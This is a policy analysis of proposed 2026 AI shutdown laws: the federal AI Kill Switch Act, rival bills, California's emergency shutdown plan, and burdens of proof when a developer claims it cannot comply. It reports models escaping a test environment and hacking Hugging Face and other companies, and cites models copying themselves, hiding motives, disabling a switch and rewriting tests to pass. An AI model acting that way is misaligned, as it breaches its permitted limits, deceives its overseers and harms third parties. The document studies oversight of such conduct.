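In July 2026, the month after the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, members of Congress proposed giving officials direct power to order an AI model shut down. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the proposal came days after OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models had escaped a closed environment and broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. One of them was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not yet released, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

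Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. The intrusion made the bill seem urgent but did not shape its wording, since the copy on Lieu's website is timestamped 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed it. On 6 August, Lieu said that Congress needed to pass the bill that year. By then, Anthropic's and Meta's models had also hacked other companies during cybersecurity tests, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

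### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act covers

A company must meet three conditions to be a "covered entity" under the bill. It must operate a covered technology or a system that includes one. It must offer that technology to others through an API, hosted service or similar mechanism. It and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

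A covered technology is an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, valued at the market price of US cloud computing. A system above this threshold is covered even if the company trained it on its own chips and paid less than $100 million.

Suppose a developer used $150 million of computing power to develop a model called Heron and earned $600 million from it last year through the API. That developer would be covered, but a start-up with an equally powerful model and $40 million in sales would not, even though its model could do as much damage. A cloud company that resells Heron could also be covered if it earned enough from the model. Covering resellers matters because only the reseller can stop the model on a service such as Amazon's Bedrock.

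The bill's revenue condition may exempt new models, because it counts revenue from "such technology", which could mean one model or all the large models a company offers. If it means one model, Heron would be exempt in the year of its launch because it had earned nothing the year before. Fable 5 would have been exempt in June 2026 for the same reason. An unreleased model, like the one that attacked Hugging Face, earns nothing and has no outside users. A court might well prefer the broader reading, because the narrower one would exempt each model during the months when its developer knows least about how it behaves in use.

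The Department of Homeland Security could settle the question when it updates both definitions, which it would have to do through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the models' capabilities, how companies deploy them and the need to cover firms whose work could advance AI with national security uses. Companies that offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would remain exempt.

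### The four required capabilities

The bill would require a covered company to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, shut the technology down, and suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use. It does not specify how a shutdown differs from stopping inference. Because the bill covers whole AI systems, a shutdown may include the software around a model, such as the tools an agent uses.

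The power to suspend particular users is a form of selective shutdown. It applies to anyone the company or the Secretary of Homeland Security identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident, a breach of the law or a breach of the company's terms of service. A "use pattern" might be requests from 300 accounts that all probe hospital networks in the same way. To suspend it, a company needs monitoring that can recognise the pattern, which is much harder to build than an off switch. The bill does not require companies to sort users by nationality, so a company that met all four requirements could still face the problem Anthropic had in June.

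The duty would begin only after CISA issued a rule imposing it, which it would have 90 days to do. That deadline is optimistic, given that financial regulators missed a one-year deadline for their rules under the GENIUS Act. The emergency powers do not depend on the rule, so officials could order a shutdown before any company had a duty to prepare for one. CISA would also have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting models down, so companies might have to build the capability before they saw the standards.

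The bill imposes an ordinary capability duty rather than a capability condition, because a company could release a model before having the means to stop it. It requires no drill, certificate or inspection before release, although CISA could use its subpoena power to demand documents and testimony at any time. Lieu compares the bill to crash testing for cars. This overstates what the bill does, since carmakers run crash tests before they sell a car, and the bill mostly deals with faults after they appear.

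CISA would also have to consider requiring a graduated set of measures, an idea O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2023. A company might slow a model's answers, restrict users' access, reduce its computing power, disable one of its functions or suspend the model. It might also move services that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes several of these as required capabilities, but the bill only obliges CISA to consider them. If CISA decided against them, a company would need only the four basic capabilities.

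### What counts as an incident

Homeland Security could issue an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The bill recognises four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down a covered technology.
- The technology does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
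- The technology conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Examples of lost control include a model that disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure, changes its own safety restrictions, subverts monitoring or obtains its own weights without permission. A model with its own weights might be able to copy itself to machines its developer does not control.

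Only the category for deaths and economic damage requires anyone to have suffered harm. Officials could therefore act early, but the definition of lost control also covers trivial events. Suppose a programmer asks Heron to fix some software so that it passes its tests, and Heron changes the tests instead. Read literally, the bill treats this as a covered incident because Heron has pursued a goal nobody intended, even though the programmer has lost only ten minutes. The developer's main protection is that an order must be proportionate.

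The bill's definitions fit deliberate misuse less well. In June, officials worried that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model for hacking. Nobody had sabotaged a shutdown, and there were no reported deaths. The model had not obviously pursued a goal of its own, since it was doing what users asked. Homeland Security would have struggled to call this a covered incident, so the bill would probably not have replaced the export-control order. The bill also does not limit the Commerce Department's power to issue another such order.

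The bill might not cover the attack on Hugging Face, because it excludes incidents during red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and during "other structured testing". OpenAI's models were being tested when they escaped, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied. Homeland Security could reasonably reply that red-teaming under the bill happens in a controlled environment, which did not include Hugging Face's servers. But the bill does not define structured testing, and it would be clearer if the exclusion ended when a model reached systems outside the test.

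### From the order to the appeal

Before issuing an order, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The order could require any of the four actions in the capability rule, or a milder one. The company would carry out the order on its own systems. Officials would have no switch of their own and no direct access to the servers, according to Anadolu.

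The company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (records of how the model had been running). This would prevent it from deleting a model to hide what went wrong, and allow it to restore the service if the order ended. It would also have to notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it had carried out the order.

CISA would then have to verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or other forensic work. This is much stronger than accepting the company's word, but the bill sets no deadline for verification and specifies no test that would prove every copy had stopped. The Secretary would have to report to Congress on the incident and the order. That report could be important to outsiders because the bill exempts companies' non-public submissions from freedom of information laws.

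Suppose the order arrives at noon on Monday 1 March 2027. The company has 48 hours, until noon on Wednesday, to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The model stays off in the meantime because a petition does not suspend the order. If the company petitions at the last moment, the Secretary has until 8 March to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also file a challenge in the federal appeals court in Washington by 30 April, 60 days after the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

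Fable 5 was offline for about 18 days. An outage that long could end before a court had considered the shutdown order, unless the judges agreed to suspend the order at the start of the case. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and does not require the Secretary to review it once the company has fixed the fault.

### What disobedience would cost

Homeland Security could fine a company up to $2 million for each day of an ordinary violation, such as not having the required capability. The maximum rises to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, such as by defying an order.

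A covered company with $500 million a year in revenue from its models takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. For a company with $36.5 billion a year, which takes in $100 million a day, the same fine would be a fifth of daily revenue. A fixed sum therefore deters the largest developers least, even though they probably run the models with the most users. The EU's daily penalty for ignoring an order about an AI system is a percentage of turnover, but at 5 per cent it would cost the larger company only $5 million a day if it had no other business.

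These are maximum fines, and the company would be entitled to notice and a hearing. Officials would have to consider how serious the violation was, how much the company was to blame, whether it had tried in good faith to comply and whether it had reported the problem itself. A minor violation or "technical defect" would not count as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. Ten days without a working shutdown capability might bring no fine if the cause was a software fault. This grace period is sensible for a fault found in a drill, but it covers the whole section, including emergency orders, and a dangerous model could do a lot of harm in 30 days.

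The bill would let the Attorney General seek faster relief in court, including when a violation was about to occur. It has no separate rule for a company that says it is technically unable to comply.

### Published weights

A developer that only publishes its model's weights seems to fall outside the bill, because it offers no API or hosted service and may earn nothing from the model. The phrase "other similar mechanism" might cover a download page, but giving users a copy of the model is very different from hosting it for them. Lieu has said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which he called "a difficult problem" because their developers can no longer fix them. The sponsors did not rule out making such models "part of the alert system" later.

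Companies that host an open-weight model for others could still be covered, and they would be able to carry out the duty. If a cloud business earned $500 million by running Heron from downloaded weights, it would need the four capabilities even though Heron's developer did not.

The bill is less carefully worded for developers that publish a model and also sell access to it. Their hosted service brings them under the bill, so they must be able to stop inference of "a covered technology of such covered entity", and the bill does not limit this requirement to copies they control. The first drafts of California's SB 1047 caused alarm for much the same reason, and the state legislature later added the words "controlled by" the developer. Lieu's comments suggest that Congress would want a similar limit.

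When updating the definitions, CISA would have to consider how developers make weights available. It could use the updates to exempt downloaded copies or to cover publishers that the bill now leaves out. If it covered those publishers without changing the four capabilities, their duty would be impossible to perform.

### Three bills that put the duty elsewhere

The AI Emergency Button Act, from Louisiana Republican John Kennedy, is the closest Senate counterpart. Kennedy said it would require any advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). As he describes it, the bill would require models to have a shutdown capability, which Lieu and Moran's bill does not. But Kennedy would let the companies decide whether to use the switch. This avoids giving the government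 a new power, but a company worried about its customers and competitors could leave a dangerous model running.

The Stop Rogue AI Act concerns organisations that have AI agents running on their networks. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 9 September. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for finding agents, checking who built and operates them, monitoring them and revoking their access at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). The standards would also cover tamper-proof logs of agents' actions, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

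Suppose a bank discovers that an agent inside a supplier's software is copying customer records. Under standards of this kind, the bank would have the agent in its inventory and could cut off its access without waiting for the model's developer. The developer might be slow to respond, or might have published the weights and have no control over the agent. This would protect the bank's own network, but the agent could keep working elsewhere.

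The standards would be guidance for most businesses, but federal agencies and contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents. The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and Infoblox, which sell security or internet services. Infoblox, whose business includes the domain name system (the internet's address directory), praised the bill's reliance on that system. The standards may still be a good idea, but these commercial interests are a reason for NIST to take advice from others.

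The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, relies mainly on disclosure and outside assessment. Companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development and had more than $50 million in revenue over the previous three years would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it and hire an independent auditor every year. The framework would have to explain how the company responds to critical safety incidents, but the bill does not list a shutdown capability among the required contents. If a company promised in its framework to shut down a model in certain circumstances, the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the promise. A cautious company might therefore avoid making such a promise, as it might under California's SB 53.

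Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed outside organisation to assess them at least every six months. The assessor would judge whether their safeguards were adequate and whether they had kept their promises. It could recommend corrective action, which might include building a better way to stop a model. For developers of this size, these assessments could produce more evidence before an emergency than the Kill Switch Act would.

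The FRONTIER Act also fits the Hugging Face incident better. It would require developers to report a loss of control within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under the Kill Switch Act, and it does not exclude loss of control during tests. It applies to models that a company uses only internally. It would also cover open-weight models, because it counts making a model available for copying as deployment. The developer would have to publish a risk report no later than the release. Penalties for violating these transparency and reporting rules could reach $1 million a day.

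### Arguments over a federal switch

A power to turn off a company's main product is open to misuse, and critics had already suspected a political motive behind the June order. The Kill Switch Act would give companies more protection than they had in June, since officials would have to identify a covered incident, choose a proportionate response, report to Congress and defend the order in court. But the Secretary would both decide whether an incident had occurred and hear the first appeal. A hostile administration could ignore a petition for five days while the company lost customers. Requiring a court to approve any order that lasted more than a few days would limit that risk and still allow a quick shutdown.

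The clause on suspending users raises a related concern, because the Secretary could name an account that had only broken a company's terms of service. The bill requires companies to be able to suspend such an account, but it does not expressly require them to do so at the Secretary's request without an emergency order. CISA's rule would need to distinguish the ability to suspend an account from a duty to suspend it.

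Broad definitions make misuse easier. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that the open-ended duty in Kennedy's bill might cover search engines and medical software, and he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into tools that analyse prescriptions. Lieu and Moran's thresholds of $100 million and $500 million address most of this objection, since few medical products would meet them, but not the complaint that changing a software test could count as losing control of a model. Congress could fix that by requiring a serious risk of harm in every category.

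Stopping a model would also hurt people who rely on it. CISA would have to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it wrote the capability rule, but the bill does not repeat that requirement for individual orders. An order must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. Suppose a hospital group uses Heron to schedule surgery, and Homeland Security orders a shutdown over an unrelated attack on a bank. The developer would have to notify the hospitals where practicable, but would not have to give them time to switch to another system. The graduated measures would help if CISA made them compulsory. Hospitals would still need their own fallback, because a model can fail without any order.

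A shutdown duty might lead officials and customers to wrongly treat a model as safe because it has a switch. The switch is useful only if someone notices the problem in time, and OpenAI took longer to recognise GPT-4o's flattery than to make its first fix. A capable model might also resist being shut down. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* points out that AI models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a switch. The Kill Switch Act makes concealment a ground for an order, but officials are less likely to find out about it when a model conceals things well.

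Supporters reply that the largest developers should at least be able to stop what they run, which no law now guarantees, according to a statement in the sponsors' press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. They also deny that the duty would slow the industry. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares such controls to the brakes that let a driver go fast, and expects developers who have them to win customers in riskier markets. That may be true of customers such as banks, but it is also a reason to expect developers to build the controls without a law. The duty is worth having even if it is not enough, provided that someone tests the switch. The bill does not require a drill, and this is a more serious weakness than the fact that a switch cannot stop every danger.

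An order could also restrict an American model while foreign models with the same abilities remained available. Anthropic made a version of this argument about Fable 5 in June. Maldonado proposed requiring the government to rule out foreign equivalents first, but the Kill Switch Act does not include this test. The Center for Data Innovation complained earlier that chip controls would make foreign customers fear a shutdown by Washington, and that complaint also applies to hosted models.

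This argument is strong when the danger is what a model can teach or help people to do, because those people can turn to another supplier. It is much weaker when a particular system is out of control. Stopping an agent that is attacking a hospital protects the hospital even if similar models exist. The bill's incidents mostly concern models that act against their developers' intentions, so the availability of foreign models is a poor reason to reject the bill, though it is a good reason not to expand the list of incidents to cover every dangerous ability.

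### The bills in December 2026

None of the four bills had become law by early December. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee on 26 November. On 16 September, Kennedy had asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate if nobody objects. Paul objected and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. The bill could still go through the ordinary process after Paul's objection.

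Senate leaders had focused on a different bill, which the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, the Republican Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were negotiating. According to Semafor, it was the only one with a realistic chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said it dealt with catastrophic biological or nuclear risks, which does not obviously include a duty to shut models down. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by mid-September there was almost no chance of passing anything before the November elections. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), they reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

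These bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in the new Congress, and committee work would start again.

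## California's emergency shutdown plan, September to December 2026

California's Governor Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 on 18 September 2026, while Congress was failing to agree on a shutdown bill. The order told state agencies to consider whether developers of the most advanced models should have to build a kill switch. Two years earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, which included such a requirement. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) links his change of mind to growing public alarm. Hacking by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had added to that alarm, as had the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that the technology could kill everyone.

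### What the September order asked for

The order required the Government Operations Agency (GovOps) and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters, to recommend changes to state law by 16 November. It did not require any company to install a switch. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the agencies had to consider whether a mandatory switch was technically feasible and would be effective, and how an independent body could keep verifying that it worked. They also had to consider placing independent auditors inside AI companies and making companies report more of the incidents in which they lose control of a model.

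On 23 September, Newsom named four outside advisers (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). Jason Goldman was the first White House chief digital officer. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, works on legal and regulatory systems for AI. Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study once ran the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Rob Reich of Stanford University advised the federal AI Safety Institute. Goldman said the order raised some of the hardest questions in the field, including whether anyone can reliably shut a model down.

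### What a developer would have to prepare

GovOps consulted the four advisers and the emergency services office when writing its non-binding report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The report is dated 16 November, and Newsom released it on 18 November.

Every large developer would need a protocol for containing and shutting down a dangerous model. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who campaigns for the plan, explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the company would have to test the protocol, look for ways to make the shutdown fail, and have an independent evaluator check the protocol. The tests would have to consider whether the model might resist or copy its weights elsewhere, and whether outsiders could get into the shutdown controls.

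Suppose the developer of the imaginary model Heron uses it as an agent to maintain the company's own servers. If the shutdown command passes through software that Heron can edit, Heron could block the command, perhaps by accident while tidying the code. A tester could give a copy of Heron the same access in a closed environment, order a shutdown and see whether the copy stops. To test whether Heron could be copied out of the company's network unnoticed, the tester could try to send out a very large file. A hacker who reached the shutdown controls could also switch off a model that hospitals rely on.

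These tests would go further than SB 1047 or the federal AI Kill Switch Act, neither of which called for a drill. But a developer will be reluctant to cut off paying customers for one, so it may practise on a spare copy of the model or in one region. Such a drill can show that the shutdown command works, but not that the developer knows where all the model's live copies are.

The plan would also cover some companies that other rules do not. SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the federal bill uses a similar threshold. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside auditing of AI companies, welcomed the report's view that heavy spending on AI research should be enough to bring a company under the rules, whatever its revenue. A laboratory that had spent billions of dollars on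 an unreleased model and sold nothing could therefore need a shutdown protocol.

### When the state could step in

State officials could order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control of the model, according to UA.News. The order would take effect immediately. The developer could challenge it and ask a judge for a temporary injunction to suspend it during the case, but the model would have to stay off until the judge granted the injunction.

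Officials would have to use the least restrictive measures that would remove the threat, and rescind the order once the imminent danger had passed. The federal bill has no comparable rule on ending an order. After each order, the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate what happened, identify lessons and update its safety guidance.

In a hypothetical case, Heron's agents start probing the control systems of Californian water companies on a Friday night. If the developer immediately cuts the agents' internet access, the state does not need to act. If the developer's executives spend the night arguing, the state could order the developer to cut that access, but would have no good reason to stop Heron from helping students with their homework. The developer would have to obey that night and could ask a judge for relief on Monday. The state would have to lift the order once the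 developer had found and repaired the fault.

It is less clear what would happen if the developer tried to contain the agents and failed. CalMatters says the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to act, while Wiblin says it would apply when a company isn't already acting. Neither description clearly covers a developer that blocks half of the agents' accounts while the other half continue the attack. The public would need protection just as much as if the developer had refused, so a bill should make the power depend on whether the danger is under control, not on whether the company is trying to control it.

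Officials would need evidence quickly, and much of it would come from the developer. Under the report's proposal, companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to file most incident reports, and they would have to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. Two days is still too long during an attack, and even under SB 53's existing 24-hour rule for imminent danger, victims may alert the state before the developer does.

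### Who would verify the switch

Newsom had signed two laws earlier in September that would help supply the inspectors. AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which assess AI systems and models for safety and risk.

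An analysis of SB 813 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, written before the bill passed, describes how a new state commission would oversee the two kinds of inspector. The commission would write minimum standards for checking that a system met California's legal requirements, and advanced standards for systems that went well beyond them. It would also decide how to suspend or remove registered auditors, and which of them were qualified to become IVOs. Newsom's order directs GovOps to publish the criteria for IVOs.

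The November report would make this oversight compulsory for large developers. The state would set the standards and license the IVOs, which would turn the standards into test procedures and carry out ongoing assessments. The IVOs would have enough access to the models for this work and would give regulators unredacted findings. According to the Governor of California, verification would cover training, development and deployment, so an IVO could discover a missing switch before the model's public release. Whether the developer could still release the model would depend on the wording of the law. If the law barred release, the rule would be a capability condition like the one for stablecoins.

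If the state required developers to be able to stop all inference on a hosted model within an hour, an IVO might test this by calling a drill without warning, sending its own requests from several places, and comparing the results with the developer's server records. If the model kept answering in one region, the state would receive that finding in full, even if the company considered it commercially sensitive.

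A licensed IVO is unlikely to test a shutdown before the middle of 2027. Under Newsom's order, GovOps must publish the IVO criteria by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the auditor registry by 1 December 2027. Organisations will then need time to apply. Wiblin also warns that there are too few qualified evaluators to examine every large developer in depth. Evaluators would have to divide their time between shutdown tests and other work, and AVERI wants IVOs to give first priority to monitoring recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. The report would let the state limit this practice.

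### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

A company that hires its own auditor can replace it the next year. Rif Saurous of the evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them (CalMatters).

The report recommends that the state license auditors, revoke the licence of any that are not independent or expert enough, and consider assigning auditors to companies. Assignment would probably do more than licensing to relieve the pressure that Saurous described, because a company could not punish a frank auditor by hiring someone else. An auditor who wanted to please a client might describe a failed drill as an area for improvement, and a regulator would find it hard to prove a commercial motive. With few qualified auditors, however, the state might have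 to keep sending the same one to the same company, and the two could grow too friendly.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, praised the report's section on IVOs but pointed out that it leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays them. The report does propose a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, which would fund CalCompute, a public cloud-computing project. The surcharge would raise money only if companies kept paying for their audits. It would also make each audit more expensive, giving companies a reason to buy less auditing unless the state set a minimum amount.

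### Copies outside the developer's control

These measures are easiest to apply to a hosted model. According to Al Bayan, the report recognises the problem of copies on outside servers. CalMatters' list of the main recommendations includes no separate rule for open-weight models or for copies held by customers and cloud companies, though a news summary may omit such details.

The effect on open weights would depend on what a developer had to demonstrate. A developer that had to show it could stop every copy could not publish its weights, while a duty limited to the copies it controlled, as in the final version of SB 1047, would leave downloaded copies running. The red-teaming requirement may help prevent an escape if a company tests whether a model can copy its own weights, but it would not affect weights the company had published deliberately.

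Copies held by a cloud reseller are easier to include, but the IVO would need the reseller's cooperation. An IVO that inspected only Heron's developer could confirm that the developer had asked Amazon to stop the model on Bedrock, but not that Amazon had done so. The law could solve this by giving IVOs access to resellers or by requiring developers to secure that access in their contracts. Similar contracts could cover a copy in a customer's own data centre, though customers such as armies would probably refuse to sign them.

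Under the standing rules, a developer that said it could not shut down its model would be in a weak position. According to Wiblin, companies would have to prove that they were complying, and a court could forbid a company that failed to do so from developing further models until it could. That is a strong incentive, but it would not stop the model already in use. Wiblin's account leaves open who would have to prove what if a company claimed for the first time, after receiving an emergency order, that it could not comply.

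### How people responded

Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged that the report had advanced discussion of issues such as independent evaluation. He did not take a position on the shutdown power in the comments CalMatters reported. California's proposal partly provides the transparent and fair process Anthropic asked for in June, because it would allow court review and require officials to lift the order when the danger passes.

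The Governor of California published a selection of favourable responses the day after the release. Bullock had expected the kill-switch section to be "kind of silly / not useful" but was pleasantly surprised by its advice on how emergency powers should work. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, expected arguments over cost, timing, logistics and the division of power between the states and the federal government.

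CalMatters pointed out that the report deals only with catastrophic risk and does not consider discrimination by automated systems, job losses or harm to children. Some of the report's authors replied that once California has credentialed auditors to test for catastrophic risks, it will be easier to test for other harms. The narrow scope is an advantage for a shutdown power, because an official who could switch off a chatbot over any of these harms would have far more opportunities to misuse the power.

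### Federal pre-emption and the courts

The Trump administration has opposed strict state regulation of AI. In December 2025 the White House ordered officials to identify "onerous" state AI laws, and the administration has repeatedly proposed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Newsom Signs Executive Order to Strengthen AI Safeguards, Clashing with Federal Policy* (2026). It has also tied some federal broadband funding to state compliance. In September, Trump dismissed calls to slow AI development as a "conspiracy". No federal agency appears to have responded formally to the November report by early December.

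Federal law can override state law (pre-emption), but a general ban on state AI rules would require an act of Congress. Wiblin thinks there is almost no chance that the current Congress will pass one, and expects the public backlash against AI to make it difficult in the next. He advocates for the plan, but his forecast is plausible because Democrats will control Congress from January.

He considers lawsuits a greater threat, and expects companies to argue that a shutdown law violates free speech, regulates activity outside California or denies them due process. The due process argument would be that an order takes effect before any hearing. American courts have long let officials act first in an emergency, for example by destroying spoiled food, if the owner can challenge the decision afterwards. A shutdown order would be easier to defend on this basis if the law guaranteed a hearing within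 days.

The argument about California's borders is harder to assess. An order to a company in San Francisco could stop a model on servers in Virginia for users in Texas. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a Californian law on pork that affected farms in other states, but that law only restricted what people could sell in California. The state could try to limit an order to Californian users. That might be enough if people were using a model to commit fraud in California, but an agent attacking a Californian water company could be taking instructions from a user anywhere. A company might also argue that a model's answers are protected speech. The least-restrictive rule would help the state, because an order that stopped an agent from breaking into computers would be much easier to defend than one that stopped a chatbot from answering questions.

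### From recommendation to law

Xavier Becerra, who will succeed Newsom in January, has promised to move quickly with the legislature to enact "real shutdown authority", along with safety standards, independent verification and fuller incident reporting. The speaker of the Assembly has said that AI safety will be a top priority. But legislators could not introduce bills before 7 December, so the plan had no statutory text at the start of December.

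A bill passed in the ordinary way in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028, according to Wiblin. An urgency measure would take effect as soon as the governor signed it, but would need a two-thirds vote in both houses. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats, though they might have to weaken the bill to keep all their members' votes. The governor could instead call a special session, as AVERI has urged and Governor Newsom suggested in September. A simple majority could then pass the bill, which would take effect about three months after the session ended.

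If the law took effect early, developers might have to prove that their shutdown switches worked before the state had licensed anyone to check them. A law passed in a special session that ended on 31 March 2027 would take effect around the end of June, less than two months after the deadline for the IVO criteria. The legislature could let the emergency power begin immediately and phase in the verification duty, but until the state licensed verifiers, officials would have to rely on a company's own assurance that its model could be stopped.

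## Who must prove that a shutdown is impossible

A developer ordered to shut down an AI system may reply that it cannot. The EU's AI Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and published accounts of California's plan do not specify who must then prove what. American courts have long dealt with claims that an order is impossible to obey, mostly in cases about missing money or records.

### Three ways to divide the proof

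A legislature could make the authority prove that the developer was able to comply. The authority would bear both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion, and the developer could win without presenting any evidence. The main argument for this rule is that switching off a company's product is a drastic use of state power. Maldonado complains that the government presented its evidence against Fable 5 only verbally, and she wants companies to get written notice, time to respond and fix the problem, and a right of appeal. But her argument concerns the reasons for an order, such as whether foreign models have the same dangerous ability. An authority can have good evidence of a danger and know almost nothing about the developer's servers, so a law could require the authority to prove the danger but not the developer's ability to comply.

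The developer holds most of the evidence of its ability, and in an emergency officials might have only hours to obtain and understand it.

Alternatively, the law could require the developer to produce evidence that it could not comply, after which the authority would have to persuade the decision-maker that it could have. This gets the facts from the party that has them, and still protects an honest developer when the evidence is evenly balanced. However, a developer could hand over 5,000 pages of technical records and leave officials to find an access route it had not mentioned. A stricter rule would also require the developer to persuade the decision-maker that it could not comply.

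A capability condition requires the developer to prove before release that it can shut the system down. This avoids most of the dispute over whether a shutdown is impossible, because inability is itself the breach, as it would be for a stablecoin issuer under the GENIUS Act. It is also easier to prove that a switch works than that no switch could exist. But the condition outlaws every product that its maker cannot stop, including useful ones that would never have done any harm.

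The best rule depends partly on which mistake would be worse. Wrongly accepting a plea of inability can leave a dangerous model running, while wrongly rejecting one penalises a developer for failing to do something it could not do. Suppose a tribunal thinks the first mistake would do nine times as much harm as the second. If *p* is the probability that the plea is true, accepting it has an expected harm of 9 × (1 − *p*) and rejecting it has an expected harm of *p*. Accepting is better only if *p* is greater than 0.9, so the developer should have to meet a high standard of proof. If the model is only a nuisance and the fine would bankrupt the company, the ratio might be reversed, in which case the tribunal should accept any plea with more than a 10 per cent chance of being true.

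This calculation leaves out what developers do beforehand. If they know that a tribunal will readily excuse them for being unable to shut a system down, they have less reason to build in a way to do so.

### The inability defence in civil contempt

A person who disobeys an American court's order may be in contempt of court. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience, while civil contempt pressures someone to obey, often through a daily fine or a jail term that ends when they comply. This pressure is pointless if the person cannot comply, so courts accept present inability as a defence.

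In *Maggio v. Zeitz* (1948), the U.S. Supreme Court explained what each side must prove before and after an order to hand over property. Joseph Maggio ran a camera business that went bankrupt in 1942. The trustee collecting its property for creditors accused him of having taken stock the year before, and in August 1943 a bankruptcy official ordered him to hand it over. When he did not, the district court ordered him jailed until he complied. The appeals court upheld the jailing order while admitting it knew he could not comply. The Supreme Court set aside both decisions.

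Before a court issues such an order, the trustee must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the goods or their proceeds still exist and that the person has them. The U.S. Supreme Court kept this burden on the trustee even though it recognised that the bankrupt often has all the evidence and benefits from hiding it. A court may infer that someone who once had the goods still has them, but the inference weakens with time. The inference is stronger for account books, which have little resale value, than for stock that sells easily.

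By the same reasoning, a developer that cut off a whole country's access to its model during a drill in March can probably do so again in April, provided that the model still runs on the same servers. The inference would fail for downloaded copies if the developer had published the weights in between.

After the order became final, Maggio could no longer argue that he had never had the goods. He could still show that he did not have them now, and the court had to weigh his evidence. The case went back to the trial court, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, which decided it in *In re Luma Camera Service, Inc* (1949). Maggio still did not explain where the goods, worth $17,500, had gone, but he, his relatives and a clergyman described how he had lived since the order. He had been too ill to work since 1944, had borrowed against his life insurance, and lived in a house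 whose exterior had not been painted for 15 years. The judge believed them and found, on this circumstantial evidence, that he was unable to comply.

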